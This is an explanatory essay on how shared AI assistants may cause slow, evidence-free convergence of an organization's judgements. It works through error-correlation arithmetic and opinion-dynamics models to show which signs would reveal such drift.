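# Detecting slow drift in an organization's beliefs when its members share AI assistants

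## Why growing agreement can be a warning or a good sign

People who work together often come to agree more closely because they learn the same things. But if most analysts at a firm, or most policy staff in a ministry, put their questions to the same chatbot, their judgements can also become more alike without any new evidence. From outside, both kinds of agreement look much the same because opinions differ less than they used to, so telling them apart takes some definitions and a little arithmetic.

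Here, an organization's beliefs are the distribution of its members' judgements on the questions it must decide, together with its official positions. A hospital's beliefs about a new blood thinner include each doctor's opinion of the drug and the hospital's written guideline, which may change before or after the doctors' opinions do. Belief drift is a gradual change in the distribution of judgements that new evidence does not explain. The doctors' beliefs have drifted if they gradually come to favour the drug over eighteen months in which no trial reports, even if the drug later turns out to be the better one. If they change their minds because a large trial reports, that isn't drift.

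The doctors' average opinion can shift while they disagree as much as before, or it can stay the same while their opinions move closer to it. Dispersion is how far members' judgements on one question lie from each other, usually measured by variance, so it reflects only the second change. Homogenization is a broader term for any fall in the differences between people's outputs, whether in wording, ideas or judgements. Homogenized wording is weak evidence of homogenized judgement, because twenty memos with similar wording can still recommend twenty different things.

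A shared assistant is an AI system, or several systems with similar answers, that many members of one organization consult. The definition includes several systems because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found correlated errors across language models, with stronger correlation among more capable models. A firm where half the staff use one company's model and half use a rival's may therefore have, in effect, one assistant.

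Nobody appears to have tracked one organization's beliefs through years of AI use. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) reviews the evidence on convergence and lists long-term studies of people's reasoning among the things the field lacks. For now, the case for concern rests on statistics, shorter studies and how widely people use AI.

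### How much people use AI at work

In the United States, AI use at work is common but far from universal. According to Gallup's workplace indicators page, *Artificial Intelligence*, 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. That last share was 21% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 38,375 adults and found that 45% of workers use AI for work at least once a month.

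National averages understate the exposure of some employers. Gallup found daily AI use at 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, against 8% to 17% in the other seven industries. In Gallup's data for the second quarter of 2026, 51% of people who use AI at work use it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research, and 39% for general assistance or problem-solving. Research and problem-solving are the worrying uses here because an assistant can supply the judgement itself.

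It is less clear whether assistants are displacing conversation between colleagues. *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (Hale, 2026) covered a report that employees now ask AI what they used to ask co-workers. But in Gallup's November article, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), most frequent users reported no change in collaboration, though they reported spending less time searching and writing. Gallup's indicators do not include how many people in the same organization ask the same system about the same decision, which would be the most useful figure here.

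### What makes colleagues converge

Suppose twenty credit officers at a bank each estimate what share of a certain class of loans will default, and their estimates become more similar over a year. Why might that happen?

Perhaps the twenty officers agree because they have all read the same new repayment data, and the data are informative. That kind of agreement is healthy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of how to combine human and machine decisions, points out that when individuals do better than chance, agreement between them suggests a correct answer. But this inference is strongest when their errors are independent, and shared evidence, like a shared assistant, makes them less so. If the repayment data contain a mistake, it will affect all twenty officers. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this kind of problem, in which a decision maker relies on experts who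 are not independent because they share information.

Or the officers have been talking. Influence between colleagues can spread good arguments, and it can also spread nothing more than a number. Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that social influence makes estimates converge without making them more accurate, and Becker and colleagues added in 2017 that the effect depends on the network, roughly on who listens to whom. (How influence of this sort plays out over time is the business of opinion-dynamics models.)

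Incentives to conform can also make stated estimates converge, even if private estimates do not. If a bank's head of credit is known to like optimistic forecasts, junior officers may raise theirs slightly without believing the higher figures. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, mentions conformity and groupthink as pressures that can let majority advice dominate a decision.

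Finally, the officers may all have asked the same chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of correlated errors in AI forecasts, calls AI-assisted forecasting a qualitatively new form of social influence, because many people privately consult one authoritative source that is always available. This privacy makes the influence hard to notice. An officer who defers to the head of credit usually knows it, and colleagues can see it happen. But if twenty officers each consult the chatbot at their own desks, they may find in a meeting that they all agree and count this as twenty independent confirmations.

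Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, use the term "belief offloading" for the extreme case, in which a person lets an assistant settle what they believe. On their account, the person adopts a belief because of the assistant's output, reasons or acts on it, and continues to do so later and in other contexts. Someone who has the assistant collect the arguments and then decides for herself is only delegating. Their workplace example is a manager who reviews job applicants with an AI ranking and gradually adopts the ranking's criteria, until the team argues less about candidates. They also suggest that offloading can matter even if it is uncommon, because people who do it influence people who don't. Their work is conceptual, and they say the size and direction of the effects are open empirical questions.

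These causes mix. One officer asks the chatbot, persuades two others over lunch, and a fourth goes along because the meeting has run late.

### Why averaging cancels only independent errors

Organizations pool judgements when they average forecasts, take votes or have a second person check the first. Pooling works because people err in different directions. If one officer guesses two points too high and another two points too low, their average is right. But if they all guess two points too high, the average is also two points too high, however many officers are included.

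Error correlation, written r, is the degree to which people are wrong in the same direction on the same questions. At r = 0 their errors are unrelated, and at r = 1 they make identical mistakes. Take n people whose errors all have the same variance σ², and suppose every pair of them has the same correlation r. Then

variance of the group average's error = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

The second term in the bracket shrinks as the group grows. The first does not. Since n fully independent judges would achieve σ²/n, one can ask how many independent judges would give an average as accurate as that of the actual group. Dividing σ² by the expression above gives the effective number of judgements:

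effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

When r = 0, this equals n. When r is above 0, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r as n grows. *Odds Law* (2026), which derives the same formula for votes, gives the example of a thousand-member committee with a correlation of 0.1, whose vote share varies about as much as that of ten independent voters. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, considers twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their judgments reduces random noise to 0.29 of one member's. But it removes bias only about as well as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel's verdict becomes much steadier but hardly less biased.

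The idea predates language models. The formula follows from the "design effect" that Leslie Kish described for survey samples in 1965. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on this number "tend to be remarkably low".

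Yes-or-no votes are a partial exception. *Odds Law* proves that if the shared influence only adds noise, and each voter remains more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote still converges on the truth as the group grows, but more slowly. The lasting damage comes on questions where the shared source makes members more likely to be wrong than right. Those questions are also harder to spot, because fewer people dissent and prompt a second look. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) includes a simulation of fourteen advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two advisers take each side on about 95% of questions. If the hidden variables that drive their answers have a correlation of 0.5, that falls to 63%, and the whole panel is more likely to be wrong together. The same arithmetic would hold for staff.

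### Twenty people and one assistant

Return to the credit officers and let their errors be independent, each with variance 1. The assistant is better than any of them: its error has variance 0.25 and is independent of theirs. It gives all twenty the same answer, and therefore the same error. Each officer reports a blend, with weight w on the assistant and 1 − w on her own estimate. Her error variance is then

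(1 − w)² + 0.25w²

which is smallest at w = 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. At that weight it equals 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, down from 1. An officer who leans on the assistant this hard isn't being lazy. It is the best she can do for her own accuracy.

For the group average, the officers' own errors still cancel and the assistant's error doesn't:

(1 − w)²/20 + 0.25w²

Without the assistant, the group's error variance is 1/20 = 0.05. At w = 0.8 it is 0.002 + 0.16 = 0.162, more than three times as large, even though each officer's error variance has fallen to a fifth of what it was. Each officer's error variance is now 0.20, and the covariance between any two officers' errors is 0.16, so their correlation is r = 0.8. The effective number of judgements is therefore 20/(1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2.

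The group's average estimate is most accurate when each officer gives the assistant a weight of about 0.17. This is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), where 0.05 is the error variance of the officers' pooled estimate and 0.25 is the assistant's. The group average then has an error variance of 0.042, slightly better than the 0.05 it would have without the assistant. But an officer who uses this weight has a personal error variance of 0.70, when she could have had 0.20 by relying on the assistant more. If the bank rewards personal accuracy, she has no reason to limit herself to 0.17.

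| Assistant's error variance | Weight on assistant | One person's error variance | Dispersion (variance) | Error correlation r | Effective number | Group average's error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none used | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 16.8 | 0.042 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 9.4 | 0.050 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.162 |
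| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 0.034 |

A bank that scored its officers one at a time would see each improve by 80% and would probably buy more licences. It would notice the loss only if it scored their average or checked whether they miss in the same direction. The officers' agreement would mislead the bank further, because dispersion has fallen from 1 to 0.04. An analyst who used that spread to estimate the precision of the average, with the usual assumption of independence, would expect a typical error about nine times smaller than the true one.

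A real organization may differ from this example. If one officer decides alone, without pooling estimates, the relevant figure is 0.20 and the assistant is a clear gain, although a bank has a different problem if its officers all lean the same way on thousands of loans. People may also give the assistant less weight than 0.8. *More Isn't Always Better* cites evidence that decision-makers often overvalue their own estimates and undervalue advice. In the example, any weight below one third leaves the group better off than having no assistant, so undervaluing its advice that much would make individuals somewhat less accurate but protect the group's average.

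The formula for the effective number also assumes equal error variances and equal correlations, but real offices contain both heavy users and abstainers. The variance of a plain average is still easy to calculate for such a mix. If some officers use the assistant at weight 0.8 and the rest don't use it at all, the group gains with up to five users, breaks even at six and loses from seven on. The break-even number is six whatever the size of the organization, though seven users among a thousand do negligible harm. Six in twenty is 30%, close to Gallup's 32% for use a few times a week or more. This is a coincidence and shouldn't be read as a forecast, because frequent users don't necessarily give the assistant a weight of 0.8 on any particular question.

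### When convergence helps

A better assistant can make the group more accurate even if the weight stays at 0.8. If the assistant's error has variance s, the group average has variance 0.002 + 0.64s, which is below 0.05 whenever s is below about 0.075. At s = 0.05, the last row of the table, the officers are as tightly bunched as before and their effective number is only about 2, yet their average is better than when they worked alone. A group with a low effective number adds little to what one of its members already knows, but it can still be right.

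The threshold is demanding, since an error variance of 0.075 is roughly what one would get by averaging thirteen of the officers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) concludes that taking more AI advice helps an individual when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate. When a group pools its judgements, the assistant has to be accurate compared with the group's average, not just with the typical member, because relying on it makes the members' judgements less independent.

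The credit officers may not have been very independent to begin with, since they share training, data and a boss. If their errors already correlated at 0.2 before the assistant arrived, the average of all twenty would have had an error variance of 0.24, and the assistant, with variance 0.25 and weight 0.8, would lower it to 0.17. The tripling in the main example depends on a starting correlation of zero. Above about 0.12, the assistant reduces the error variance instead of raising it. That benefit depends heavily on whether the assistant's errors are independent of the profession's, and a model that has learned from the same industry reports as the officers might well repeat their mistakes.

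Agreement also has benefits besides accuracy. Sourati and colleagues grant that too much diversity makes coordination and communication harder, and that some standardization can reduce these problems. But they warn that converging on even optimal algorithms can lower the quality of decisions in complex systems.

The algebra also applies to sources other than AI. If a new set of repayment data replaced the assistant, with the same error variance and weight, every figure in the table would stay the same. Dispersion would still fall, r would still rise, and the effective number would still drop. A bank that tracked only those quantities could not tell whether a year of growing agreement came from learning or drift. It would also need to find out what evidence arrived, who consulted the assistant, and what they thought beforehand.

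## What opinion-dynamics models predict

The credit officers in the last example each blended a single chatbot answer into an estimate. Colleagues in a real bank read each other's memos month after month, so an influence too small to notice in one memo could add up. Opinion dynamics is the branch of mathematical sociology that studies such repeated influence. In 2025 and 2026, three groups of researchers built opinion-dynamics models that include an AI system. All three models imply that an assistant can move an organization's beliefs without new evidence. They differ on what an outside observer would see, and in one of them people's opinions can shift while staying exactly as far apart as before.

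### Averaging, with and without an anchor

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, everyone repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around her, including her own:

xᵢ(k+1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(k)

Here xᵢ(k) is person i's opinion in round k, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight she gives to person j's opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose three officers expect default rates of 2%, 4% and 9%, and each gives half the weight to her own figure and a quarter to each colleague's. After one round their estimates are 4.25%, 4.75% and 6%, and over further rounds all three converge to 5%, the average of their starting figures.

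Now suppose the officer at 9% is the head of credit, and all three officers give her figure half the weight and the other two a quarter each. After one round, everyone is at 6%. The average has risen by one percentage point without new evidence or an assistant, so a shift in the average doesn't by itself show that an assistant caused it.

A source that never changes has even more influence. If every officer gives just 5% weight to a reference document with a fixed figure, they all end up at that figure, whatever they thought at first. The weight affects only how quickly they get there. At 5%, they cover half the distance in about fourteen rounds.

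DeGroot's rule leads to complete agreement whenever chains of influence link everyone to everyone else (and opinions don't cycle). Few offices get there. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's model of 1990 adds an anchor to each person's first opinion:

xᵢ(k+1) = s · xᵢ(0) + (1 − s) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(k)

The number s measures stubbornness. At s = 0 this is DeGroot's model, and at s = 1 nobody changes their opinion. With s = 0.3 and equal weights on all three, the officers move closer together but still disagree, settling at 4.1%, 4.7% and 6.2%. *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2015) uses the word "prejudices" for the first opinions, and *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) covers both models and their relatives. Notation varies between papers. In *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities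 on Networks* (2026), for instance, s means openness to influence, the reverse of its meaning here.

The anchor seems to matter for real people. In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,832 US residents, put them in groups of four and had each group discuss a controversial statement. They kept the 697 groups in which all four members finished and gave valid answers. The standard deviation of opinion within a group fell by an average of 0.08 between the first and last public posts, while a DeGroot model fitted to the data produced a fall of 0.37.

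In both models, as long as people only average their opinions, no opinion can leave the range in which the group's opinions began. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) states this property formally. If every officer once expected between 2% and 9%, and a year later several expect 11%, something from outside the group, whether evidence or an assistant, must have influenced them.

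### An assistant that edits what colleagues read

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, place the AI system between writer and reader. Let opinions on some policy run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). An analyst with opinion x asks the assistant to polish her memo, and what her colleagues read expresses the opinion

f(x) = m · x + (1 − m) · ν

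The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of her own opinion that survives the editing. The neutral point ν is the opinion toward which the assistant pulls what people write. Only an analyst who is already at ν gets her opinion back unchanged. (Tsirtsis and colleagues also measured such pulls in several language models, which belongs with the auditing of assistants.) Putting f into the Friedkin–Johnsen rule gives

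xᵢ(k+1) = s · xᵢ(0) + (1 − s) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · [m · xⱼ(k) + (1 − m) · ν]

Compared with the original rule, colleagues' influence shrinks by the factor m, and a constant pull toward ν replaces what is lost. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the assistant to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. The fixed reference document had the same role, but here the anchors keep people from moving all the way to the assistant's opinion.

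To find where the average ends up, assume that everyone is equally stubborn and equally influential. Write x̄ for the average opinion. In the long run it stops changing, so it must satisfy

x̄ = s · x̄(0) + (1 − s) · [m · x̄ + (1 − m) · ν]

Solving for x̄ and subtracting the starting average gives the lasting shift:

shift = [(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))] × (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0))

The last part, (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)), is the one-off bias, the average change if the assistant edits everyone's first opinion once and nobody reads the result. The fraction in front is the amplification factor.

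Suppose s = 0.3, m = 0.8, ν = 0.7, and the average starts at 0.5. A single edit shifts the average expressed opinion by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The amplification factor is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, so the lasting shift in what people believe is about 0.064. Most of this shift happens in the first three rounds, as the average rises from 0.5 to 0.528, 0.544 and 0.552. It then approaches 0.564. The length of a round in a real office is unknown, but it might be a week of memos or a quarterly planning cycle.

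The factor exceeds 1, amplifying the bias, only if m(1 − s) is greater than s. If the analysts were more stubborn, with s = 0.5, the factor would be 0.83 and the organization would move by less than the one-off bias. As s approaches 0, the average approaches ν.

The model also limits drift by keeping first opinions fixed forever. Over several years, this assumption seems to understate the drift, because people forget what they first thought and new recruits form their first opinions from memos that the assistant has already edited. Suppose, as an extension of the model, that each person's anchor resets to their current opinion whenever the average settles. Each time the average settles again, 68% of the previous distance to ν remains. The average settles at 0.564 the first time, 0.607 the second and 0.637 the third, even though the assistant's bias stays the same.

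Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on real social networks. The main network was a part of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line f with curves estimated from edits by one model, Gemma 3 12B, and had the assistant edit the posts of 60% of users. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the model's bias, by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It moved furthest where opinion was almost evenly split and the assistant favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

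The factor of 8.9 multiplies a small number, so the shift itself can still be modest. In the simple formula, a factor that large requires a stubbornness s of about 0.1 or less. Professionals who are accountable for their judgements may well be more stubborn than that, though nobody seems to have measured s in a workplace where people use an assistant.

#### What happens to the spread of opinion

When the credit officers blended the chatbot's answer into their estimates, their dispersion collapsed. An assistant that only edits memos has a different effect, which a short calculation beyond Tsirtsis and colleagues' own results brings out. Suppose that everyone weighs all members of the organization equally, herself included. Then everybody reads the same average, and in the long run

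xᵢ = s · xᵢ(0) + (1 − s) · (the average opinion in the edited memos)

The second term is the same for everyone, so two people who started 0.4 apart end s × 0.4 = 0.12 apart, whatever the values of m and ν. Because the assistant has moved everyone by the same amount, the spread of opinions is the same as it would have been without the assistant, but the average has moved by 0.064.

The written opinions do draw together, because editing multiplies every difference between authors by m. The standard deviation of opinions in the memos is therefore a fifth smaller than that of the authors' beliefs. A bank that monitored only the dispersion of its officers' privately reported judgements would see nothing wrong. If it monitored only the memos, it would see opinions narrow although the officers' beliefs had not, and it might miss the shift in those beliefs.

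The result depends on everyone reading everyone else's memos. Suppose two departments read only their own memos, and their average beliefs start at 0.3 and 0.7. Without the assistant, the averages stay there. With the assistant, and with the same s, m and ν as before, the first average moves to 0.43 and the second, already at ν, doesn't move. The gap between them falls by about a third. When departments are isolated in this way, convergence between them can reveal the assistant's influence even where the spread within each department cannot.

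The same equation implies that comparing users with non-users inside a firm can miss the drift. Suppose a representative 60% of staff have their memos edited by the assistant and the rest write unaided. The average shifts by about 0.044 in both groups, because both read the same mixture of memos. Detecting the drift would require a comparison with people who don't read the firm's memos.

### An assistant that learns from its users

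So far ν has stayed fixed, but companies retrain their models, and many assistants search documents that their users wrote recently. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models the effect on language. In its model, the long-run diversity of people's writing depends on whether they share a fixed assistant, share one that keeps learning from their output, or use personalized assistants. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest treatment for beliefs.

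They start from DeGroot's model, without anchors, and add an aggregator, an AI system whose output a(k) is a summary of what people believe:

xᵢ(k+1) = (1 − βᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · xⱼ(k) + βᵢ · a(k)

a(k+1) = ρ · a(k) + (1 − ρ) · Σⱼ αⱼ · xⱼ(k)

In the first equation, βᵢ is the weight person i gives the assistant. In the second, αⱼ is person j's share of the training data, and ρ is how much of its old output the assistant keeps at each update, so a low ρ means fast updating. The equations form a feedback loop because the assistant learns from beliefs it has already influenced.

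In this model, each person begins with one private signal, equal to the truth plus independent noise, and no further evidence arrives. The best possible estimate of the truth is the plain average of all the signals. People reach a consensus with or without the assistant, but it usually gives some people's signals too much weight. The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and that average, and the assistant helps if it narrows the gap.

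Acemoglu and colleagues then divide the population into a larger and a smaller group whose members mostly talk among themselves. To illustrate their formula for the consensus, suppose the larger group has two thirds of the people, links within a group are five times as likely as links between groups, and everyone gives the assistant a weight of 0.3. The larger group starts with a belief of 1 and the smaller group with a belief of 0, so the right answer is 0.667.

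| Larger group's share of the training data | Consensus without assistant | With fast updating (ρ = 0.1) | With slow updating (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67%, its share of the people | 0.759 | 0.713 | 0.682 |
| 90% | 0.759 | 0.829 | 0.876 |

Without the assistant, the larger group already has too much influence. An assistant trained on a fair cross-section corrects about half of this imbalance if it updates fast and most of it if it updates slowly, because slow updating preserves the fair initial sample. If the larger group supplies 90% of the training data, the assistant worsens the imbalance, and slow updating does more harm than fast because it preserves a lopsided sample. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when both groups rely on the assistant equally, it always worsens the imbalance once the larger group's share of the training data passes a limit, which is 80% for groups of this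 relative size. When people rely on the assistant only lightly, giving the smaller group extra weight helps at moderate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

Their main theorem concerns whether a designer who doesn't know exactly how segregated the population is, or how much each group relies on the assistant, can choose training shares that narrow the learning gap in every case. If the assistant updates slowly enough, a whole range of shares works. If it updates too quickly, with ρ below a threshold, practically none do (the set of suitable choices has measure zero). The faster the assistant updates, the more closely it follows current beliefs, which group talk and its own earlier answers have already distorted. The proof assumes fairly strong segregation, and the threshold depends on the sizes of the groups and the range of segregation considered.

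A second result compares one global assistant with several local ones. There are now two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of one of them. A local aggregator learns about a topic only from the group that knows it, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local aggregators improve learning on both topics. Replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because a single set of training shares can't favour the right experts on both. The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Local aggregators learn from the right people by construction, and people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of zero, which DeGroot averaging counts like any other opinion.

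#### An assistant that searches the firm's own documents

Acemoglu and colleagues don't discuss assistants inside firms, so what follows is inference. Many companies connect their assistant to internal memos, tickets and meeting notes. The underlying model may not change for months, but the search index might change every night. If the assistant bases its answers largely on what it finds in that index, it behaves like an aggregator with a low ρ. For example, an officer's AI-drafted memo on loan defaults could enter the index on Monday, and the assistant could use it on Tuesday to help answer a colleague's question on the same subject.

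The training shares αⱼ then correspond to how much each group writes, or how high its documents rank in the search. A sales department of two hundred will usually write more than a risk team of ten, even about risk. The result on local aggregators suggests letting the assistant answer risk questions from the risk team's documents only. The result on speed suggests keeping AI-drafted text out of the index until someone has checked it against an outside source.

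The case for slow updating is weaker for a firm than the theorem suggests. In the model, no new evidence arrives after the first round, so an up-to-date assistant has no advantage. A bank whose assistant ignored the latest repayment data would avoid errors from recycled opinions but make others by relying on outdated evidence. The model supports recycling opinions more slowly, but it gives no reason to delay new evidence.

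### Evidence counted twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models people who keep receiving new evidence and so have repeated chances to correct themselves. N agents, one assistant and N − 1 people, all try to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each of them makes a new measurement with independent noise. The people don't talk to each other. Each person tells the assistant what she believes and how confident she is, the assistant combines all the reports, and each person combines the result with her own measurements.

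Everyone mistakenly treats the assistant as an independent source. Suppose an officer has concluded that defaults will rise. The assistant's summary partly reflects her own report, but she reads it as confirmation and becomes more confident. In the next round she reports that higher confidence, which goes into the next summary. Each round counts her original evidence again, along with everyone else's.

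Whether this gets out of hand depends on trust. Let t1 be the weight the assistant gives to each person's report, and t2 the weight each person gives to the assistant's summary, where 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. Confidence here is the reciprocal of the variance, which adds up across independent pieces of evidence. If each of the N − 1 people reports one unit of confidence, the assistant adds up (N − 1) · t1 units, and each person takes back (N − 1) · t1 · t2. So one trip around the loop multiplies old evidence by that number. Qiu and colleagues prove that if

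(N − 1) · t1 · t2 > 1

the group's shared belief never converges to the truth, however much evidence arrives. At or below 1, it does. They call the first outcome lock-in. Above the threshold, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a constant amount per round. The early measurements, with their accidental errors, drown out all the later ones.

Their example has N = 101. With a hundred people, the threshold is reached when t1 and t2 are both 0.1, meaning each side discounts the other's stated confidence tenfold. If both are 0.12, each trip around the loop multiplies old evidence by 1.44, and ten trips multiply it by about 38. In their numerical runs, beliefs converged to the truth when this multiplier was 0.9. At exactly 1.0 they still tended toward the truth, but with too much confidence, and at 1.1 every run settled on a wrong value.

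A large employer has a large N, but that doesn't guarantee lock-in. Qiu and colleagues note in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets bigger. For example, if the assistant averages a hundred reports instead of adding up their confidence, t1 is 1/100 and the product is just t2. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves. Whether the condition is easy or hard to meet depends on whether language models absorb what users write more by averaging or by adding, which is still an open question.

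The second qualification is that the theorem does not imply a large error. With N = 101 and both trust levels at 0.12, the belief that locks in is a weighted average of many hundreds of early measurements, and a rough calculation puts its typical error at only a few per cent of a single measurement's. The main problem is that the group stops learning and is far too sure of itself. If the early measurements share an error, though, the group can lock in a serious mistake.

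Qiu and colleagues also ran the loop with language models in place of equations. A hundred AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1 Nano, held written opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, an "authority" running on the same model read all the opinions and sent the agents a summary, and the agents revised their views. On all four topics, diversity fell and the agents ended near one extreme. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, their average opinion moved from about 0.5 to close to 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, over two hundred rounds.

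The equations don't explain that destination. If all the agents count equally, a loop that double-counts their starting opinions should lock in something near 0.5. The agents probably brought in a leaning of their own, a possibility to which other simulations give a good deal of support. Nor did any new evidence arrive during the runs, so they demonstrate convergence but can't show whether the agents would have resisted correction. (Qiu and colleagues' analysis of real chat logs is a separate matter, and belongs with the natural experiments.)

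### The signs each model predicts

Suppose an organization records its members' judgements twice on a control question, meaning one on which no relevant evidence arrives between the two measurements. The table gives each model's predictions, derived from the equations above.

| | Assistant edits memos | Assistant learns from its users | Evidence counted twice, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
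| Average judgement | Moves toward ν, possibly beyond the range of first opinions | Moves toward the groups that supply most of the training data, within the original range | Settles where the early evidence happened to point |
| Dispersion of held judgements | Unchanged if everyone reads everyone; departments that read only their own memos draw closer together | Falls to zero, as it would without the assistant | Falls |
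| Most distinctive sign | Memos agree more than private answers do | The assistant's answers follow recent internal opinion | Confidence grows much faster than evidence |
| If the assistant goes away | Average returns toward first opinions | Consensus stays where it is | People fall back on their own evidence |

Dispersion is a poor indicator of the assistant's influence. In the first model it may not change at all in response to the assistant, and in the second it falls with or without one. Private first judgements, recorded before people consult the assistant or colleagues, are more useful. A bank that keeps its officers' first judgements can measure how far the eventual consensus lies from the average of those judgements. This distance is the learning gap if the judgements were independent and equally well informed. The bank can also check whether any officer's opinion has moved outside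 the original range.

The last row is the most promising to test, because an outage or a cancelled contract can create the necessary conditions. In the first model, with s = 0.3, 30% of the shift disappears in each round without the assistant. Genuine learning would not reverse just because the assistant was unavailable, so a reversal would suggest drift. A shift that persists could still be drift, because drift also persists in the second model.

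The entry for the third model seems inconsistent with the term "lock-in", because in the equations everyone keeps a separate record of her own evidence and can return to it as soon as the loop breaks. Few people keep such a record in their heads, and Qiu and colleagues expect locked-in beliefs to be hard to change. An organization that writes down first judgements at least has those to return to.

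### Why simulated staff cannot set the alarm

These models don't give the number a monitoring team would most like to have, which is how much movement is too much. Simulating the staff with AI agents is an unreliable way to find it, because AI agents differ from people in how fast their opinions converge and where those opinions go, the two things that matter most here. Such a simulation would give a few hundred agents the job titles and opinions of the staff, let them talk with and without an assistant, and set the alarm at the most movement seen without the assistant.

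The best comparison of how much people and AI agents converge in discussion is again by Chuang and colleagues. They gave AI agents the demographic details and opening opinions of their human participants and had them hold the same discussions. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 on a six-point scale among the people, and by 0.34 among agents running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. The agents gave in too readily to their discussion partners. After further training on transcripts of the human discussions, the agents converged less than the people did, with a fall of 0.06.

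A bank that took 0.34 as the normal effect of conversation would ignore a fall more than three times as large as the one in the human groups, while a norm of 0.06 would lead it to treat ordinary conversation as a warning sign. Even the human figure of 0.10 isn't a threshold for colleagues who have shared an office for years, because it comes from strangers who met online for less than half an hour.

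*Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann, 2025) reports experiments in which pairs of agents discussed twelve topics, using six models. Within a round or two, the agents' opinions usually moved toward a point close to the answer the model gives when it has not been assigned an opinion. This pull explained more of the movement than any other single factor. The agents' influence on each other mattered relatively more in the two more capable models, whose opinions also moved least. Fine-tuning a model on opinionated messages about climate change shifted the point toward the opinions in those messages.

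Larger groups behave similarly. In *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, Nasim and Fay (2026) had networks of thirty agents exchange opinions on eight claims, with nobody campaigning for either side. The variance of opinion fell on every claim, by 29% to 45%. The average opinion also moved toward rejecting false claims and accepting well-supported ones, even though the starting distribution was the same for all eight. Nasim and Fay say their findings describe artificial populations, not human opinion.

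A bank that used simulated staff as its baseline could therefore miss the drift it was looking for. If the simulated staff run on the same model as the bank's assistant, or on one with similar leanings, they will drift toward those leanings even in the simulation without an assistant. Real staff who drift the same way will then match the baseline and look normal.

The classical equations may not describe AI agents. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models revise a stated probability after receiving a peer's. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of revisions fell outside the range between the two opinions, which averaging can't produce, and 5% to 24% of revisions after a clear disagreement moved away from the peer. In simulations of 10,000 agents based on these measurements, the layout of the network explained almost none of the outcome. The model's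 own drift and the wording of the messages determined it. With four of the eight models, most simulated groups came to believe false claims. The largest of these models has nine billion parameters, so frontier systems may behave differently.

Other groups of agents do follow the standard models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents running on DeepSeek V3 stayed very close to the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, while agents running on Mistral Large fitted them poorly. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) also fits both models to networks of AI agents, and Nasim and Fay report that giving each agent a built-in bias improves such fits substantially. A bank that simulated its staff would therefore get a different threshold from each vendor's language model and could not tell which was closest to its own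 people.

A monitoring team can still introduce a drift of known size among simulated staff and check whether its statistics detect it. But setting the threshold requires repeated measurements of real people, including some whom the assistant doesn't reach even through their colleagues' memos.

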